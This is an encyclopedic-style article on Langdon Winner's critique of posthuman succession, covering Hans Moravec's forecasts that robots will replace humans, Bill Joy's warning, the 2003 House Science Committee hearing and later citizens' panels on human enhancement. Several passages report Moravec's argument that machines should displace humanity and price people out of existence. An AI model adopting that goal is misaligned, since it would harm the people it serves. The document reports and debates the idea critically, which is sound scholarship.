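# Langdon Winner's "Resistance Is Futile" and the dispute over posthuman successors

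## Moravec's successors and Winner's theory of technology before 2001



"Resistance Is Futile: The Posthuman Condition and Its Advocates" is a chapter by the American political theorist Langdon Winner in *Is Human Nature Obsolete?*, a collection of essays on genetics and bioengineering. MIT Press dates the chapter to 2004, but the printed book has a 2005 copyright. Winner attacks the idea that humanity should give way to more intelligent successors, which he treats as the ideology of a small elite. Its best-known advocate is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who expects robots to displace humans and welcomes the prospect. The dispute is partly about whether such a future would be good and partly about who, if anyone, gets to choose it. Both men had worked out most of their views long before the chapter appeared.

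### Moravec's forecast and his reasons

Moravec made his case to general readers in two books. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "artificial progeny" have taken its place. In *Robot* (1998), he predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.

The dates come from an estimate of computing power in Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article based on the first book. He began with the retina, the best understood large piece of the human nervous system. It sends about a million signals to the brain, each refreshed ten times a second, and a computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such signal. The retina therefore does the work of about a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied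 the retina's figure by 10,000, a compromise between the two ratios, to get 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since 1900, so a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

Moravec later revised his figures. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he scaled up by weight instead and got 100 trillion instructions per second, ten times his earlier number. Faster growth in computer power offset much of that increase. In the preface to *Robot* (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*), he recalled thinking in 1978 that a crash programme might succeed in ten years. His estimate was forty years in both 1988 and 1998, but the price of the machine he had in mind fell from $10,000 to $1,000. He thought his timescale was probably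 too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

Such an estimate gives a date for the hardware but doesn't explain how the software will be developed. Moravec expected robotics to retrace the evolution of animal minds. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) he sketched four generations of robot, a decade each: a reptile-like machine from 2000, one that learns from 2010, one that rehearses its actions in an internal model of the world from 2020, and one that reasons like a human from 2030. He wrote in 1999 that it would count against his view if computers became powerful enough to match the whole brain but still lacked some human or animal skill. Researchers would then have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack, though he saw no evidence of one.

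Moravec appealed to evolution and competition to explain why anyone would build such machines. Humans pass on both genes and culture, and culture changes far faster, but so far it has needed human bodies to carry it. *Mind Children* predicts that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people.

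In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, because each step towards them is likely to benefit the people who make, sell and use them. Nobody therefore has to aim at this result. This argument from incentives gives good grounds for expecting people to buy the next improvement, but weaker grounds for thinking that nobody could halt the series, since governments do sometimes forbid profitable things.

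Moravec also thought the outcome a good one. He regarded the robots as children, "ourselves in more potent form", and concluded that humans should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Before then, taxes on automated companies would pay for a comfortable human retirement. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile of him for *Wired*, Moravec gave survival as another reason, saying that sooner or later a comet, an epidemic or a change in the sun would bring a catastrophe that biological humans could not handle.

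Platt asked about the rights of people who do not want any of this. Moravec replied, "They'll get used to it." He compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and said that progress, like natural evolution, "is inflicted on people." He also said nobody would impose the robots by force. People would choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and so on up to a machine that claims to be conscious.

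Moravec left some room for politics. In his 1994 paper, human voters write the tax laws, keep robots from voting, and require companies to build legal restraints into their machines' basic motives. These voters manage the terms of humanity's retirement, but Moravec does not describe a vote on whether to retire.

### Becoming posthuman and being replaced

Moravec describes two futures that are easy to confuse. In one, humans turn into something else. In the other, machines that were never human take over, and humans gradually disappear.

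A posthuman is a descendant or creation of humans whose capacities differ so much from theirs that it no longer counts as human. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024) describes the transhumanist picture as one of degrees, in which humans will become posthuman much as apes became human, and contrasts it with a picture in which something different replaces humans altogether.

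Many transhumanist hopes involve enhancing humans rather than replacing them. Enhancement means raising human capacities above the normal range, for instance with a drug that improves memory. Succession means that posthumans or machines replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Someone can favour enhancement and oppose succession. In 1994, Moravec suggested different laws for the two. People on Earth could improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds", but anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human being, accept a severance payment and leave the planet.

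Moravec proposed that humans could become machines by transferring their minds to computers. *After Life* describes a robot surgeon that scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program to simulate it. The patient presses a button to let the simulation stand in for the tissue, and releases it to switch back. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

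Whether the patient has survived depends on what a person is. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), Moravec defended what he called pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, so whoever preserves the process preserves the person. On the rival view, which he called body identity, the surgeon has killed the patient and built an impostor. In *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), a review of *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker*, Brad Leithauser suggested that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that a deathless human might not be human. If so, even a transfer that saved the individual would end the species.

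Moravec did not dwell on the difference between the two futures because he thought competition would eventually erase it. He argued in 1986 that an immortal mind must keep changing to keep up with its rivals, until nothing of the original remains. In the very long run it therefore "makes no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on alone or in partnership with transferred humans. That may be right over millions of years, but it is little comfort to people alive at the changeover, who would want to know whether they will be included. Moravec shared this concern, and he began the same essay by presenting mind transfer as his solution to the "annoying certainty" that machines will overtake us.

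The two ideas still appear together. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner. According to one guest, the host told a table of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

### Technology as legislation

Winner came to the subject from political theory. In the preface to *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he traces his interest to the University of California at Berkeley, where in December 1964 a student speaker urged the crowd to put their bodies upon the gears of "the machine" and make it stop. In the book, Winner asks what could be true in the old fear that technology has slipped out of human control.

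Earlier writers on technocracy had mostly imagined a new ruling class of scientists and engineers. Winner thought they should also have asked what governs, not only who. In a passage that *Reframing Technocracy* quotes at length, he asks whether certain necessities effectively direct an advanced technological society, whoever holds office. A government that depends on large technical systems has to keep them running, and much of its work becomes finding out what they require. Officials still make decisions, but within a framework that nobody in particular chose.

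Winner regarded this condition as a political failure, and partly a failure of understanding. That separates his account from Moravec's rolling boulder, which it can otherwise sound like. He complained in the introduction that studies of technology kept ending on "the same sterile conclusion," that an innovation may do great good or great harm and it is now up to mankind to decide. "Poor mankind," he added, because the experts had stopped just where people needed help deciding.

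Three years later, Winner (1980) made the argument more concrete in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay he reprinted in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986). He held that people can judge machines and structures for the forms of power and authority they embody as well as for their efficiency. In some cases, he argued, the design of a device settles a dispute in a community. In others, a technology seems to require a particular kind of political relationship, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command.

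Winner's most famous example is a set of road bridges. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* describes some two hundred overpasses on Long Island, near New York City, many with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, ordered them built low so that buses could not pass underneath. Poor and Black New Yorkers relied on public transport, while the white middle class had cars, so the bridges limited who could reach Jones Beach, the large public park that Moses had built. They had the lasting effect of a law, though no legislature had to pass one and a later mayor could not undo the arrangement with a signature.

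Orange Pill Wiki's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* notes that Bernard Joerges argued in 1999 that the restrictions on public transport along these parkways were more complicated than Winner had claimed. If other rules already kept buses off the roads, the low bridges excluded nobody. Winner kept the example, and in his preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor* he cited the recollection of a man named Koppelman that Moses had meant to keep poor city residents away from the beach. He also invited readers to look for political artifacts elsewhere.

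His wider claim does not depend on Moses, or on anyone's bad intentions. The same essay discusses a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It made tomatoes cheaper to pick, but it also replaced handpickers and favoured growers large enough to afford it. These changes reorganised rural life without anyone plotting to do so. This is why Winner compared technical innovations to laws and political foundings, which set up a framework "that will endure over many generations", in a passage quoted in a commentary on *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*. If innovations work like laws, it is reasonable to ask who took part in making them.

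Winner took up inevitability directly in "Technologies as Forms of Life", another chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*. According to the course notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, he rejected technological determinism, the doctrine that innovation drives social change and leaves people little to do but watch. He also rejected the advice to adapt because a change is "going to happen anyway". He used the term "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking, for the way people willingly remake the conditions of their lives without examining what they are doing. They thus enter a series of social contracts and learn the terms only after signing.

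Winner wrote that before *Mind Children* appeared, but it is closely relevant to Moravec's answer to Platt. Moravec held that people exercise choice each time they buy the next robot. But a household deciding whether to buy a better cleaning machine is not deciding whether humanity should have successors, and neither is anyone making a later purchase. On Winner's account, people still make that larger choice by default.

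It is harder to say what Winner wanted people to do about it. A writer for The New Atlantis, reading *The Whale and the Reactor* about 25 years after its publication, found its core arguments "rather elusive". The writer was unsure whose fault this was, but suspected that Winner had tried so hard to avoid simplistic answers that he gave no clear ones. Winner came closest to a proposal in calling for a renewal of political philosophy, so that citizens could again argue about shared ends.

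One of Winner's stories shows why he thought this necessary. Colleagues once asked him what danger there might be in electronic funds transfer, which tended to strengthen large banks at the expense of small ones. He jokingly advised them to show that it caused cancer in laboratory animals. His point was that the public would listen to hardly any objection except one about physical harm. This diagnosis is perceptive, but it gives legislators little to enact.

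### Bill Joy's warning

The fear of replacement by machines reached a much wider public in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of molecules) threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to a conversation in autumn 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans to merge with their machines.

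Joy also drew on a comparison in Moravec's *Robot* between humans and the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the two American continents, northern placental mammals displaced nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec reasoned that in a completely free market, superior robots would likewise displace humans, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Moravec suggested ways to postpone this, but Joy took it as a reason for relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies.

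The article drew attention partly because Joy had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee and was hard to dismiss as an enemy of computing. He had repeated his concerns at several Aspen Institute forums and in a CNN interview by the time Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, published a reply in July.

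## The case against posthuman succession, 2001 to 2005

In 2001, the year after Joy's article, the University of Scranton in Pennsylvania held a conference on genetic engineering. The organisers, Harold Baillie and Timothy Casey, asked the speakers whether engineering people's genes would force us to rethink what being human means, and whether what we already know suggests that there should be, and can be, effective limits. The papers became *Is Human Nature Obsolete?*, the book that contains Winner's chapter. In a 2006 review of the same title, Muhlnickel reported that the editors had added one paper written specially for the collection, but did not identify it, so it is unclear whether Winner's chapter began as a conference paper.

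Winner's article *Are Humans Obsolete?* (2002), in the autumn issue of *The Hedgehog Review*, addressed a closely related question. He then sent Congress a written statement, which appears in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the record of a hearing that April. The book containing his chapter followed in 2004 or 2005. The chapter and most of the article are behind paywalls, so the free statement is the most useful guide to his reasoning in these years. It is not a summary of the chapter, since most of it concerns new technology in general and only one passage deals with posthumans.

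The publisher's blurb, reproduced by the bookseller SlugBooks, describes Winner's chapter as a critical look at the "scientific enthusiasts of a posthuman future". Muhlnickel classed the chapter as "grand sweep" history and counted Winner among the contributors who criticise the goal of controlling the human body in order to reshape it, and who look to their own culture's history for other goals. Bendle (2002), in *Teleportation, Cyborgs and the Posthuman Ideology*, also treated the subject as an ideology, describing posthumanism as an internet-based social movement driven by "extreme scientific utopianism".

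### Who benefits and who decides

The argument begins with the question of who is supposed to benefit from science. In the 2002 article, Winner observed that from the seventeenth century to the end of the millennium, the answer was clearly humanity as a whole. Research was expected to bring better health, food, housing and education to the world's population, not only to powerful elites. He quoted Descartes, who felt bound to publish his discoveries in physics by a duty to promote "the general good of mankind".

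By this standard, succession is an odd kind of progress, because it removes the people who were supposed to benefit. The article's title and its reference to "the end of the millennium" suggest that Winner was working toward this argument. Moravec could reply that the robots are humanity's children, so humanity's descendants would still benefit. But that will satisfy only people who already accept the robots as kin, and anyone else has lost the usual reason for supporting research.

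In the written statement, Winner argued that the first and loudest descriptions of a new technology come from its promoters, who have the most to gain in the short run. They usually announce a revolution that will make everyone wealthier, wiser and more democratic. People with doubts speak later and more hesitantly, and are often denounced as irrational. Winner's example was Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* described the environmental damage from chemical pesticides. The chemical industry attacked her credentials, although she was a noted scientist.

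Winner did not expect professional ethicists to correct the imbalance. He wrote that bioethicists discuss many fascinating things but rarely say "no". In his view, scholars who care about their careers tend to grow too close to the scientists they study and tell those scientists what they want to hear. He therefore advised Congress against creating a new profession of nanotechnology ethicists.

He also thought that promoters would build their own tastes into whatever they made. With heavy sarcasm, he described "godlike spirits" in Cambridge, Palo Alto and other high-tech centres who would refashion creation and put the values of Happy Meals and $200 trainers into "the smallest crevasses of the material universe". This is more rhetoric than argument, but it applies even better to succession than to nanotechnology. Whoever designed a successor species would have a large influence on what it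 cared about, and the rest of humanity couldn't reject a bad choice as consumers can reject a product.

Muhlnickel also reported that Winner and two other contributors, Lisa Sowle Cahill and Diane Paul, argue that commercial forces exploit the desire for children and family life and turn it into projects for controlling children's bodies. If marketing can do that, purchases are poor evidence of what people would otherwise have wanted. This weakens Moravec's claim that people will consent to the robots by buying them.

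Winner's main target was the claim that a technology is inevitable and will arrive whatever the public decides, which he called "a clever ploy". He argued that it excludes people from decisions about a change they have only just heard of, because it makes any suggestion from them seem foolish. He quoted the motto of the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago: "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms."

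Scientists had made this claim about remaking human beings long before Moravec. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of debates about the new biology, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg proposed a field called "algeny" in 1966, a kind of genetic alchemy that would transform humans. He alternated between warning and advocacy, and based his arguments mainly on the belief that new biological technologies would inevitably shape the future.

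Kurzweil later elaborated the claim, accepting that any single technology eventually levels off but arguing that another then takes over, so the overall curve keeps getting steeper. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that this lets him get around sceptics' objections and still insist that superhuman intelligence is coming. The drawback is that hardly any failure of a particular technology could count against his view. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises a 2024 essay by Sam Altman of OpenAI on grounds much like Winner's. The essay traces a line from the Stone Age to a coming "Intelligence Age", which makes the decisions of particular firms and investors look like the result of a historical logic "that no one chose".

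Winner's more practical reason for involving the public was that "citizens pay the bills". They and their grandchildren will also live with the results. NetFuture (2003), a newsletter that carried an abridged version of the statement, put the nanotechnology bill then before Congress at $2.36 billion over three years. In his one passage on posthumans, Winner reported that some people wondered whether it was a good idea to divide the human species, and whether public funds should pay for "such ghoulish research". The word "ghoulish" strongly suggests that he shared their doubts.

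This argument gives taxpayers a claim on government research, but much less of one on a company that spends its own money. Moravec expected companies to build the robots, so Winner has to justify public control over private work by its consequences for everyone else.

Winner proposed as a general rule that people should judge a technology superior if its effects are reversible, and warned that nanotechnology might have irreversible effects on the environment or on living species. He did not apply the rule to succession in the statement, but it clearly fits. Once people give way to successors, they will no longer be in charge and may no longer exist, so they could not count on reversing the decision if they came to regret it. The rule is a reason for caution, but it is not enough to justify a ban. Some irreversible changes are welcome, such as the eradication of smallpox, and Winner did not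 explain how to weigh a permanent gain against the risk of a permanent loss.

He also objected that technologists work in the wrong order. Common sense, in his view, is to start with people's needs, debate them and then choose the means. Nanotechnologists, as he described them, already had the means and were looking for uses that would attract money, and he remarked that "one can always find something." His examples included targeted medicines, new weapons, and aids for elderly and disabled people.

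As a general objection this is weak, because good things often come from techniques developed before anyone has a purpose for them. The philosopher Don Ihde, in Metanexus' *H-: Of Which Human Are We Post?*, mentions the Post-it note, which gave a useless glue a whole new set of uses. The order matters more for succession, because successors who work out their purposes after taking over may settle on ones that humans do not share.

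These complaints stem from a suspicion of mastery as a goal. Winner asked whether research should continue the long effort to dominate nature or seek harmony with it. He cited the Atlantic cod, which began to disappear after bigger boats and better tracking brought astonishing catches. He preferred approaches that work with natural processes, such as green design and biomimicry. This question seems closest to the chapter as Muhlnickel describes it, since the human body is also part of nature. But it will not persuade transhumanists who see disease and ageing as parts of nature that people have every reason to fight.

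### Two technologies that met resistance

None of this shows that the inevitability claim is false. People who profit from a prediction can still be right, and a forecast that discourages debate may come true anyway. Ihde attacked the forecasts more directly. He cited a survey of 1,500 technological predictions from 1890 to 1940, fewer than a third of which came true, and asked why anyone should trust Moravec or Kurzweil to do better. That is a fair reason to doubt any one forecast, but Winner needs evidence that people can refuse a technology, and a technology may fail to appear simply because it is too hard to build.

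Winner claimed that "technological change is never foreordained, the future never foreclosed". The abridged version in NetFuture omits this sentence. One could argue for consulting the public without it, since people may deserve a say in how a technology is introduced even if they can't stop it. But to defend the claim itself, Winner needed cases in which people refused a technology and the refusal lasted. He offered nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified food.

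These were familiar examples. The committee's charter for the hearing quoted a recent review by the National Academy of Sciences, which criticised the same two industries for ignoring social concerns and contrasted them with molecular biologists, who had tried to start an informed public discussion. The Academy hoped nanotechnologists would learn from the comparison. Winner, too, was answering a question from the committee about what makes for "successful adoption", and he warned that it was "increasingly risky" to leave people out. Citizens can therefore find encouragement in these examples to refuse a technology, while its promoters can use them to learn how to avoid a refusal.

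Winner blamed nuclear power's decline on "inward-looking elites" in government, business and the military. They had promised electricity "too cheap to meter" and avoided public discussion of the real costs, safety problems and waste. When these problems surfaced in the 1970s and 1980s, the coalition that was supposed to support it collapsed. Construction of new plants halted, he wrote, "possibly forever".

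Construction resumed, but slowly and at great expense. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *First new U.S. nuclear reactor since 2016 is now in operation* (2023) records the opening of a third reactor at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, seven years after Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee. A fourth Vogtle reactor followed in 2024. According to the agency's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024), the two new units opened seven years late, and their cost rose from an expected $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Utilities in South Carolina had abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017. When the last Vogtle unit opened, nobody was building another reactor in the country.

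The industry's prospects improved in 2026. In March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced a permit for TerraPower to build a plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years* (2026). Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) reported the start of work in April. Owners are also trying to revive three closed plants with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans, according to McDermott's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). One is on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the site of the country's worst commercial nuclear accident. No commercial reactor is known to have returned to service after its owner began to decommission it.

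This history makes nuclear power a weaker example than it seemed in 2003. The three plants closed largely because their electricity was too expensive, and two of them now have contracts to sell it at a premium to technology companies for their data centres. Cost was among the problems that Winner accused insiders of hiding, so the economics and the politics are hard to separate. But a refusal that depends on price can end when the price changes. The halt in construction also left the existing reactors running, and nuclear plants still produced nearly 19% of American electricity in 2023.

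The same events are hard to reconcile with the inevitability claim, because officials, and not only the technology, influenced whether the plants closed or reopened. Exelon closed the Three Mile Island reactor in 2019, saying that it was losing money and that Pennsylvania's lawmakers had refused a subsidy. In Michigan, officials encouraged the owner of the Palisades plant to reopen it and provided state funding.

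Genetically modified food supports Winner's argument better. He told the committee that EU countries refused to buy it from the United States, and that Zambia had turned down modified maize even as a gift during a severe famine. In Europe the resistance has lasted, at least on farms. The EU has authorised only two modified food crops for cultivation, a maize in 1998 and a potato in 2010, according to the Belgian website biosafety.be. A 2015 directive lets member states opt out of growing EU-approved modified crops, and EUbusiness reported a proposal to give them similar powers over modified food and feed.

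Europe has largely kept modified crops out of its fields, but it allows imports for food and animal feed. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) authorised or renewed four modified crops for these uses for ten years, subject to rules on labelling and traceability. Farmers in the EU may not grow them, but foreign farmers continue to grow modified crops. Winner's example shows that a rich and populous region can reject one use of a technology for decades, but the technology itself has continued to be used.

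The member states could not reach a qualified majority for or against the four crops, so the Commission had a legal duty to decide. That process is closer to Winner's picture of choice by default than to a public verdict.

### Refusal when many countries compete

Local refusals of new nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops were worthwhile. A country that builds no new reactors avoids their waste, whatever its neighbours do, and a European farmer can keep modified maize off the farm while Americans grow it. But a refusal of posthuman succession would have to hold nearly everywhere to work. If one country produced machines that can displace humans, a vote against them in another country's legislature would not be enough to protect the people there.

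Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, made a similar point about advanced nanotechnology in her written statement to the House Committee on Science. She argued that public and private spending was already international, so law-abiding nations that delayed would hand the lead to others. In her view, failing to develop the technology would amount to "unilateral disarmament". This is a stronger defence of inevitability than an appeal to progress, because it explains how people might bring about a result that none of them wants. Winner does not address this argument in his statement, and he can't answer it with his two examples.

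But the argument depends on what other countries do, and governments can sometimes change that by agreement. Peterson herself recommended an open international research programme with a parallel project to verify arms control. Inspectors who could check for forbidden weapons might also be able to check for some forbidden research, though research is usually easier to hide.

Peterson also observed that a serious project in 2003 would have to be large, and therefore visible and relatively easy to monitor. As tools improved around the world, faster development would become possible in places that are hard to monitor. She concluded that the safest course might be to start a fast, well-funded project under close observation. But her reasoning also supports Winner's demand that the public debate a technology early, because countries would have the best chance of enforcing a joint refusal, if they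 wanted one, while the work still required a large, visible project.

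## The 2003 hearing in Congress and the citizens' panels that followed

On 9 April 2003 the House Committee on Science held a hearing on what nanotechnology might do to society and on H.R. 766, a bill to fund nanotechnology research. Winner and Peterson testified alongside Kurzweil and Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice University on the effects of nanomaterials on the body and the environment. They spent most of the session on nanoparticles, self-replicating machines and research budgets. Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, turned the discussion to posthuman successors with a question.

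### "I hope never"

In the transcript published by the House Committee on Science, Sherman called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe". He imagined a Neanderthal looking at a Cro-Magnon and wondering, "Is that us?" He said people might soon ask the same about a new intelligence, which could be their offspring, their competitor or a bit of both. He asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's, and advised them to pick a number too distant for anyone to hold them to it.

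Kurzweil said 26 years (2029), Colvin said 45 (2048), and Peterson, who answered last, said 25 to 30 (2028 to 2033). Winner gave no number and said, "Actually, I hope never." He complained that science and engineering on this scale were "plowing onward to create a successor species to the human being". He thought the general public would be "profoundly distressed" to hear of it, and asked why public money should help produce a race of posthumans.

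This was a hope rather than a forecast, and Winner had already told the committee that he knew too little to judge how likely the various scenarios were. But he did make a testable prediction about the public. He also made a claim about researchers' aims, which Chris Bell of Texas soon asked Colvin to assess. She sided with Kurzweil and expected any new intelligence to become "part of who we are". She had earlier pointed out that none of the specific technical challenges listed by the federal nanotechnology programme involved self-replicating robots. Winner's description fits Moravec, who did want successors, much better than it fits the chemists at Rice.

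### Kurzweil's definition of the human

Kurzweil had answered Winner before Peterson could give her number. He said that people with Parkinson's disease or hearing loss already had computers in their brains, and that medicine could augment or replace almost every system of the body, so the result would "not be a successor species but really an enhancement of our human species". He defined humanity as the species "that inherently seeks to extend our own horizons". People had not stayed on the ground or on the planet, he said, and they were not staying within the limits of their biology.

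The point about implants is a good one, because a patient with an electrode in the brain is plainly still the same patient. If everybody changed by steps that small, nobody would be displaced, however strange their descendants looked.

Kurzweil's definition of a human is more doubtful. People ordinarily recognise a human by body and parentage, but Kurzweil defined humans by an ambition to keep pushing outwards. Anything with that ambition can count as human, so a machine that explores could never be humanity's successor. Winner's worry then disappears, even though no one has shown that the events he feared will not happen.

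Later in the hearing, Sherman said that, in Kurzweil's view, any self-aware, ambitious, exploring entity that evolution produces is human, whereas Winner apparently wanted to count the fingers and toes. Kurzweil did not reject this summary, though he said he liked having ten fingers and ten toes.

By this test Moravec's robots are human too. Moravec might well agree, since he thought of them as humanity's children. But calling them human does not help the people they displace. Moravec foresaw robots pricing people out of existence, and the robots' love of exploration would be no comfort to those people. Kurzweil's reply covers gradual change in people but not a takeover by separate machines, though he accepted that such machines would exist. "I think rather than developing non-biological systems, although that will happen," he said, humanity's primary destiny was to enhance its own capabilities.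 To answer Moravec, he would have to show that enhanced people could keep up with the machines, which he did not try to do in this exchange.

Winner offered no rival definition. He asked "who gets to do the counting at all", and observed that the overwhelming majority of the world's six billion people had no part in these projects and might want a say. This argument was stronger, because a definition that one inventor proposes to a committee cannot settle what everyone else wants to become. But it does not resolve the question of implants, because patients accept those individually and few would want their neighbours to vote on the decision.

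### The panels proposal becomes law

Winner asked Congress to assemble citizens' panels, small groups of "ordinary, disinterested citizens" chosen much as courts choose juries. They would read documents, question researchers, listen to arguments from various sides, deliberate, and write reports offering policy advice. He proposed two questions to begin with, neither of them about posthumans: whether military uses of nanotechnology would make people safer, and whether industrial uses would create jobs or eliminate them.

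Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, thought citizens' panels would give a platform to "the very nuts" causing trouble in Europe, meaning opponents of genetically modified food. He also feared that sociologists would become a filter between scientists and the public. Winner replied that scientists and engineers can explain how a technology works but have no special knowledge of what it will mean to the people who live with it.

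Kurzweil also defended the panels. He thought that a panel and plenty of public discussion might be better than the "complete breakdown" over genetically modified crops in Europe, and he wanted dialogue without undue regulation. Winner wanted citizens to have a real chance to say no, while Kurzweil hoped that early discussion would make a refusal less likely.

The hearing also covered competition between countries. When Brad Miller of North Carolina asked what other nations were doing about ethics and safety, Winner called for new "trans-national institutions" to debate such matters, but did not say what powers they should have. David Wu of Oregon later offered a more concrete precedent, the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which he described as a ban on experimentation that many nations had accepted. The treaty is an encouraging example for anyone who favours relinquishment, though a nuclear explosion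 is much easier to detect than a computer program.

As introduced in February, H.R. 766 required research on societal and ethical concerns but did not mention panels. The House passed it on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the National Institutes of Health summary *H.R. 766 Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. Members debated it for almost three hours, and the American Institute of Physics report *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) notes that they concentrated on possible effects on society. By then the bill included a series of small citizens' panels, as Semiconductor Digest's *House hands over $2.36 billion to nanotech; next stop is the Senate* (2003) reported. Two days after the vote, Winner told the newsletter NetFuture that his "modest proposal" had got into the bill, "much to everybody's surprise". NetFuture's editor credited the Loka Institute, an American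 organisation, with having advocated such panels for years.

The proposal nearly failed in the Senate. Winner's blog, Technopolis (2004), reported that senators had cut the language about panels over the summer, after critics claimed that earlier attempts at citizen participation had not worked. Some of it returned in the final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (U.S. Congress, 2003), which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003. The Act directs officials to keep consulting the public, using "mechanisms such as citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate". The clause was still in the Act as amended through December 2022 (U.S. Congress, 2023).

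Winner had asked for more than this. Officials could arguably satisfy the clause with educational events alone, and they need only "take into consideration" any suggestions from the discussions. The Act does name two subjects central to the dispute, the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and its use to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Congress listed these separately, whereas Kurzweil had answered a question about superhuman intelligence by talking about enhancement.

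The blog Technopolis welcomed the clause as "something of a first in U.S. lawmaking", but urged officials to follow the best available practice and not a "counterfeit" that merely consulted experts and special interests. Dick Sclove, the founder of the Loka Institute, had pointed out that the National Institutes of Health already held what it called consensus conferences, which were nothing like the open meetings of citizens in Denmark.

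### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

In March 2008, researchers at Arizona State University and North Carolina State University held a much larger exercise on the Danish model, with funding from the National Science Foundation. Its subject was human enhancement through nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes the procedure. The forum met at universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. Each site advertised for volunteers in newspapers and online, and tried to choose a group that resembled the local population. Participants who finished received $500.

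The panelists began by reading a 61-page briefing, which a Danish specialist in such panels and the director of a Washington nanotechnology project had checked for accuracy and balance. They discussed it face to face over a weekend, then joined nine two-hour online sessions with people from the other sites over the following weeks. In some of these sessions they questioned experts, including a specialist in brain implants and a philosopher of science. On a second weekend, each of the six groups agreed on recommendations and wrote its own report, and nobody tried to make the groups agree with one another.

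Sources differ on how many people took part. Hamlett and colleagues give 74, while an organisers' brochure quoted in Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement* gives 86. Powell, Colin and colleagues (2010) report in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens* that 352 people applied, 86 started and 74 finished, which explains the difference.

All six groups were concerned about whether regulation would be effective and wanted the public to have more information and more forums of this kind. Five wanted fair access to enhancements, careful safety monitoring with international standards, and priority for treating disease over enhancing the healthy. Five also recommended developing the technologies for the greatest benefit, with both public and private investment. Three wanted to protect the right to refuse enhancement. Hamlett and colleagues list no recommendation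 for relinquishment, so Rohrabacher's fear that panels would empower the "nuts" looks misplaced.

### More worried, still hopeful

The organisers gave participants the same questionnaire before and after the forum. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%. North Carolina State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* presented this drop as the main result and said participants had become "more worried and cautious".

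Another question in the same survey produced a more mixed result. People could say they had no opinion on whether the risks outweighed the benefits, and 55% did so at the start but only 3% at the end. The share who thought the risks were greater rose from 6% to 28%, while the share who thought the benefits were greater rose from 23% to 46%. A month of study evidently led many people to form a view, and more of them favoured enhancement than opposed it.

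Hamlett and colleagues report that the share of participants with worries rose from 65% to 80%, while 98% called themselves hopeful before and after. The 65% seems to leave out people who said they had no feelings either way, about a third of participants at the start. Powell and colleagues' tables include these people and list the Wisconsin group separately. At the other five sites, the share who were at least a little worried doubled from 40% to 80%, so worry spread more than Hamlett and colleagues' figures suggest. Most of those who worried were only "a little worried", but the share who were "very worried" rose from 1% to 15%.

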